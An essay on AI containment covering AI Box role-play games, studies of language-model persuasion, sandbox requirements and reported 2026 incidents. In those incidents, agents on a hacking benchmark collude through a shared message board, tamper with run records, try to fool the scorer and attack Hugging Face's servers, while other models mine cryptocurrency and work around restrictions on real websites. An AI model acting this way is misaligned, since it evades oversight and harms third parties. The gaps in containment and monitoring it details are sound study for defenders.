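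Bloom and Multicore report in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself. They do not say how many he won, only that both he and Yudkowsky got out in many but not all of their games.

Another player, Tuxedage, reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, so only one was an escape. Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI. One of these lasted two and a half hours, with stakes of $300 for playing and $750 if he got out.

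| AI player | Games as the AI | Times released | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | thousands of dollars |
| Corwin | 26 | "many", but not all | not reported |
| Tuxedage, in these two posts | 3 | 1 | $300 and $750 in one game |

There are also scattered reports of single games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing, while *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes a game the AI player lost. Unusually, pinkgothic (2015) published the log of an apparent win in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. One reader commented that anybody worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what this gatekeeper did, which is almost exactly the reaction Yudkowsky had predicted.

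### What a few games can show

The people Yudkowsky argued with had claimed that nothing anyone typed could change their minds. A single person who believes this and then releases the AI is enough to show that such confidence can be mistaken, and the wins do show this unless the players lied about the results.

The games can't show how often a gatekeeper would let the AI out. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They weren't, because in 2002 he would play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. They were more confident than most people, but they also liked this kind of argument enough to spend an evening on it. Nobody has run the test on trained staff who would lose their jobs for letting the AI out.

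Yudkowsky's five games are too few to show that real money makes gatekeepers immune, as some readers have concluded. If the stakes made no difference, three wins in five games would include both low-stakes games 30 percent of the time. The stakes were also not the only difference, since Yudkowsky thought the later gatekeepers were mostly curious and not sincerely convinced that they would hold out. The later gatekeeper who released him said afterwards that he had gone in trying not to care about the money.

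Low stakes are still a serious weakness. A gatekeeper who gives in loses $10, whereas a real one might cause a disaster. Hal Finney, a reader of the mailing list, wondered how committed the first gatekeepers had been and why they wanted to keep the AI in. He suggested that other people question gatekeepers in public before the game. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page. Such questioning would at least have established what the gatekeeper believed beforehand, which is hard to reconstruct when the transcripts are secret.

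A real AI could also offer real benefits, such as a cure that works, so the higher stakes would give the guard some reasons to let it out. A person playing a superhuman AI is presumably much less persuasive than a real one, which makes his wins more worrying and his losses less reassuring. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right to me.

### The reader behind a perfect wall

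The difficulty doesn't depend on these games. People consult a boxed AI, like any oracle, because they intend to act on its answers, so even a box that blocked every route out except a screen would leave the reader exposed to the AI's influence.

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) applies this to an AI that arrives as code in a message from another civilisation. Even if researchers run the code on a computer on the moon, they have to talk to the AI to get any benefit from running it, and they go home after work with their own feelings about what they have heard. The paper goes too far when it adds that current research indicates even well-designed boxes are useless, since a handful of role-plays can't establish that.

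Release can also happen through several decisions. In *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, the person playing the AI describes losing to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. He would answer that a test was illegal, or that he had to check with a colleague, and everything took three times as long. The AI never got out, but by the end it had the medical databases of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones and nanobots in the atmosphere.

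Under Yudkowsky's rules this was a win for the gatekeeper. The rules leave out cases where the gatekeeper accepts a dangerous gift, because he wanted to test whether an AI could change a person's mind about releasing it. Someone designing a real box would have to worry about both persuasion and dangerous gifts.

### How persuasive language models are

Researchers can now measure how persuasive actual AI systems are, though they have tested this on political opinions and donations, not on persuading a guard to open a box. Until recently the results were mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found essentially no difference between models and people (0.02 standard deviations), but the results varied a lot with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation.

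Newer models have done better. The largest comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

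Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved them by about 13. The debaters then practised against the AI that had outperformed them for two four-hour sessions. Afterwards they moved opinions by 9.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

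*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a larger effect for AI, 0.203 scale points compared with 0.135 for humans, but its comparison is less fair. The human persuaders appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the models could hold a conversation.

Persuasion is much harder outside a survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. With some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that one openly persuasive conversation produced in another group.

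The gap exists partly because 40 percent of the people in the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, so passing remarks seem to have little effect even when people see them.

This is little reassurance for a gatekeeper. Most chatbot users are protected because they would rather talk about something else, but a gatekeeper's job is to talk to the AI, and whether to release it is an obvious subject. His position is closer to that of the people who had the openly persuasive conversation.

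### A guard who expects persuasion

The guard has one advantage over them because he knows what the AI may be trying to do. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested something similar on 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the average change in opinion by about 48 percent, from about 8 points out of 100 to a little over 4. Telling people exactly which way the AI would argue made no detectable further difference.

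The warning was only a paragraph of text, and a professionally trained guard might resist better. But these conversations could be as short as three exchanges, and the participants had no reason to resist or to give in. The warning also didn't help them verify anything. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely detect false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had made things up.

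We can't tell from averages like these how likely a guard is to break a rule. If his willingness to open the box is 2 out of 100, raising it to 15 probably won't change what he does. A box fails if one guard gives in once, so its security depends on the most persuadable guard on his worst day, which none of these experiments was designed to measure.

### Making release harder

The obvious remedy is to require several people's consent. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading any one guard. If three guards must all agree and they decide independently, its chance falls to 0.1 percent. But guards who work together and read the same text don't decide independently. If persuading the first makes it 50 percent likely that each of the others will agree, the AI's chance of persuading all three is 2.5 percent, 25 times higher. Yudkowsky suggested several versions of his game in which a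 committee guards the box, but said he didn't have the time to run them.

The same rule also blocks good proposals. If each guard approves a safe and useful proposal 80 percent of the time, all three will approve it only about half the time, again assuming they decide independently.

Another remedy is to give the person who talks to the AI no means of releasing it. A second person, whom the AI doesn't know about, could read the transcripts and decide whether to release it. The AI then can't get out just by persuading the person it talks to, but the second person still reads what it wrote, and the first can still act on its advice after work. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommends that beyond some level of ability, people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI, and that beyond a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. Each step makes the AI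 less useful. At the extreme, nobody could ever release it, even if it turned out to be safe and badly needed.

The persuasion experiments suggest some simpler measures. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. But it still had an effect of nearly 10 points, and at that rate a 500-word page takes 15 minutes to arrive. The low-bandwidth oracle's short list of approved answers is a much stricter limit.

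Operators could also make a guard wait before acting, which the rules of the role-play effectively prevent. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but nobody measured how much of it would fade in a week. The guard would have to stop talking to the AI during the wait, and this would delay any response to an urgent warning from the AI, even a true one.

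## Test environments that failed in 2026

The AI agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 were working on software tasks in sandboxes. They escaped through technical routes that their developers had overlooked, not by persuading a guard. Ten years earlier, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had described what a sandbox for such a system would need, and some of their warnings closely match the events of 2026.

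### What a software box needs

*The AGI Containment Problem* sets six requirements for a box. It should have no input or output channels that its developers don't know about. Besides using the internet, a system might communicate through radio interference, read deleted files that are still on a disk, or store information that a later test can find. The system must not control its own logs, so that a programmer who inspects it sees what it really computed. Tripwires must work reliably, and the system must not be able to remove them or study them in detail. Testers should be able to reproduce a test's results and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Tests that run at the same time must not be able to communicate with each other.

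Unplugging the computer from the internet helps with the first requirement but does little for the other five. Developers may also undo this by creating a new connection to get around a technical problem.

The list is long because a capable system will probably try to pass any test it knows about, even if it lacks the property the testers are looking for. It may also try to take control of the test environment to gain information.

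The researchers give the example of an AI whose only objective is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number that fits, 2^31 − 1, or about 2.1 billion. The AI would do the same. If the software around the game could record a larger number, the AI would have a reason to look for bugs in that software too, and it might end up running code on the server. It could do this just to get a higher score, without any interest in the outside world.

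The example also shows that such testing is awkward, because a test that would reveal whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

Stricter boxes are harder to work with and limit the system more, so the researchers divide containment into three grades. Light containment is about as much trouble for developers as using a software library. Medium containment makes the system noticeably slower or harder to develop, and heavy containment severely limits its uses. Restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers, as with the low-bandwidth oracle, counts as heavy containment. In 2016, the researchers thought that existing projects needed only light containment and that their developers would probably refuse anything more. They did not expect light containment to be enough for a system that could improve itself.

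A box can also fail because it is too strict. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, the same researchers worry that if a box is too inconvenient, somebody will break an essential part of it to get some work done. They also searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They therefore recommend combining several different mechanisms, so that one flaw does not open the whole box, and adding detectors that raise an alarm when a layer fails.

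### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and submit a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, intending to isolate them completely from one another.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but the investigators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could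 not be broken into through the intended flaw.

Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat, and on the first evening one of them set up a message board that agents in other sandboxes could use. An agent that found it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

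An example shows why Babcock and his colleagues wanted to keep simultaneous tests apart. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent, but on average only two will. If the agents can communicate, those two could tell all the others how to escape, and the testers could have far more than two escapes to deal with.

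Within four hours, the agents had solved their original problem by finding a general method for producing the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. Agents that had already seen a flag produced by the shortcut called themselves "poisoned", because their records would show that they had seen it.

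They were wrong about the scorer, which made no such check. Hundreds of agents still spent days looking for ways to get past it. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, alter the records of their runs, and interfere with the scoring.

One agent coordinated much of this work. The founder of the message board passed its notes to this agent, which had the same task but a larger budget. While active, the agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it directly or indirectly. (With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent.) Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest learn more about the scorer.

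This research led agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked. On July 11, hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during that period quickly took part, and the total number of participants reached about 700. They gained access to the company's servers and began moving through its systems.

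Wijk and colleagues found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how to fool the scorer. Early accounts, including one in The Decoder, had described it as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. But many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a list of solutions would have been of little use to them.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the research on the board, and because they tended to help one another.

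At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent planted a false entry, though all the false entries the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice. The deception was almost always aimed at the automated scorer and only rarely at people, but a false entry also misleads people who rely on the records.

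These findings rest mostly on about 1,300 transcripts from a single week. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why they acted. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they marked every important removal. Greenblatt adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

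The message boards in training may matter more than anything else on that list. If agents earned higher rewards by using a board to cheat, training would have strengthened the habit, and the agents in July would already have been inclined to look for each other. The investigation didn't cover the earlier boards, so this remains a guess.

### Mining, and workarounds on real websites

In March 2026, the press reported a similar problem outside OpenAI. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training a model to carry out tasks on computers when it tried to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do.

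Mining turns computing power into money, so it looks like the resource-gathering of Minsky's machine, but only partly, because it uses up computing power that could have gone into the task. Without evidence that the model had a use for the money, it is hard to say whether the mining was a step in a plan or something the model had picked up from text about what people do with powerful computers.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports a simpler failure at Anthropic, where testers accidentally gave models internet access they shouldn't have had at that stage. The models gained unauthorized access to outside systems without technically escaping.

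In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

### Careless testers or resourceful agents?

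Bad testing contributed to these failures, but it may not explain all of them. OpenAI took a model known for its persistence, told it to hack, gave it impossible tasks, and ran it in sandboxes that turned out to be connected. In August the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Anthropic's testers left a connection open. Any security engineer would recognize these mistakes, and ordinary software would also cause trouble in a system with so many of them.

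Ordinary software would not have caused this particular trouble. Stockfish would have kept playing chess in the same sandbox, however many ways out were open. Unlike Stockfish, the agents had internal representations of the scorer, the other agents and Hugging Face's servers, and chose actions based on what they would gain.

The agents' mistake about the scorer is the best evidence for this. Layzell's evolved circuits picked up radio waves because doing so raised their actual scores. But the agents put days of work into defeating a check that did not exist, so the actual scoring can't explain what they did during that test. They acted on their own mistaken model of how they would be scored. Their interest in Hugging Face also faded when the attack turned up nothing useful about the scorer, as one would expect if the attack was a means to something else.

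The agents also had a reason to hide things, because they believed the scorer would penalize an agent if its record showed a shortcut, but not for breaking into another company. The imaginary machine that kept seized computers out of a log had the same incentive.

The agents' only major goal seems to have been passing the test. They went outside the sandbox for the same reason as the imaginary Mario player, and doing so doesn't require wanting to be free.

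The two explanations are compatible, because the attack needed both gaps in the sandbox and agents that looked for them. If OpenAI had removed either the shared connection or the agents' readiness to use it, there would have been no message board.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If careless testing were the only cause, a developer that repaired the known gaps could expect the problem to go away. If agents also treat their surroundings as a means to an end, they will probably find the gaps the developer missed. OpenAI soon provided some evidence on this.

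### Repairs, and another escape

OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20, twelve days after the test began, and shut the agents down. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026).

It also rebuilt its sandboxes so that a break-in at one point would not give access to the internet. New monitors examine the models' internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators detect a likely breach of an important boundary, they alert the staff, who must pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

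After the attack, OpenAI adopted standards that count as medium containment under the 2016 classification, which the researchers had expected developers to resist. The monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, and OpenAI says the new standards have caused long delays.

On September 20, an agent escaped again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent, which did not have permission to use the internet, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, but all of those occurred before the August repairs.

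The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. This is a sensible compromise, since the agent can practise searching without affecting anyone and the testers can repeat a run on unchanged pages. OpenAI had argued in advance that the arrangement was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI admitted that this argument assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

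According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown that should then have stopped the model failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

This incident was much smaller than the one in July, involving one agent and a chatbot rather than hundreds of agents and another company's servers. The new safeguards may be part of the reason. But the incident also supports the more worrying forecast, because an agent found a gap that remained after a month of expensive repairs.

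OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Later that month it said frontier models would no longer have any internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, confirms that this training now runs without live internet access and adds that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

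Anthropic suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations.

Using AI to test the box makes sense because AI agents found the gaps. But a model can report only the gaps it is able to find, and the next model may be able to find more. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* describes a similar limit in people, who can all design a lock that they can't pick themselves. The arrangement also relies on the testing model to report what it finds. In July, agents shared their discoveries with each other for days, so OpenAI would presumably want to check the model's reports in some other way.

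### What 35 seconds can buy

The company has also replaced the kind of shutdown that failed in September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control system breaks down, the models stop, which is the right default for a safety device.

However, the 35 seconds start at the decision, not at the breach. In September, 15 minutes passed before the alert and another 150 before the model stopped, 165 minutes in all. With the new system and an immediate decision, the total would have been just under 16 minutes. If the staff had first used the 30 minutes that the August rules allow them, it would have been about 46. Most of the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so a faster switch would hardly help further.

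Whether 16 minutes is short enough depends on what the agents are doing. In July, they posted on average about 140 messages and files every 15 minutes, which is enough to spread a discovery to a large group. They took much longer to prepare the attack on Hugging Face, but a faster future model would leave less time to react.

### Would a better box be enough?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, have hypothesized that practical safeguards could be enough to contain advanced AI. The events of 2026 don't refute this, because the sandboxes that failed were not the best anyone could build. OpenAI made large improvements within a few months once it decided to pay for them.

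One can also argue more generally that boxing is easier than the older literature supposed. Vinge's prisoner had years of its own time to plan, but real developers choose the hardware, the data and the length of each run. They can attack their own sandbox with a weaker model and fix the flaws it finds before putting a stronger one inside. They can also read much of a model's reasoning. The July agents discussed their plans at length in writing that investigators could mostly follow.

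Even a crude limit on the length of each run can help weaken an attack by AI agents. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, more than a week before OpenAI noticed anything. The agents' failure to learn much about the scorer also contributed, but the limit had apparently done more to weaken the attack by then than any alarm.

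This argument is strongest for systems about as capable as those of 2026. It assumes that the weaker model's attacks resemble the stronger one's, that developers will still be able to follow what their models write, and that they can try again after a failure. Hugging Face recovered from the attack, but Babcock and his colleagues worried about systems whose first escape could do immense damage.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky founded, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the debate about perfect boxes matters little in practice, because developers connect their systems to the internet anyway. For years people had assured them that nobody would be so careless with a powerful AI. Companies then did it routinely, because a connected system is more useful.

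In 2026, OpenAI ruled out internet access for frontier training only after its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic suspended internet access for evaluations only after Claude had acted on government websites. OpenAI accepted considerable delays as a result. Developers will evidently accept the drawbacks of containment when the alternative becomes embarrassing or dangerous enough, and they might do so earlier if a law or a customer required it.

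But the companies have disconnected only their training and tests. OpenAI's plan for managing risk uses sandboxes while a model is in research. Once employees start to use the model, the company relies on alignment tests and close monitoring, and after release it relies on protections against misuse and misalignment. Customers buy agents to act on real websites and files, so the company eventually has to let the model out of the sandbox to earn anything from it.

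The box then has to make pre-release tests safe and their results trustworthy, as the researchers of 2016 wanted. These aims can conflict. An agent that can reach only a stored copy of the web can't damage a government site, but if it recognises the copy, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave on the live internet. Testers can make the copy more realistic, or they can allow limited, supervised access to real sites, which brings back some of the risk they disconnected the agent to avoid.
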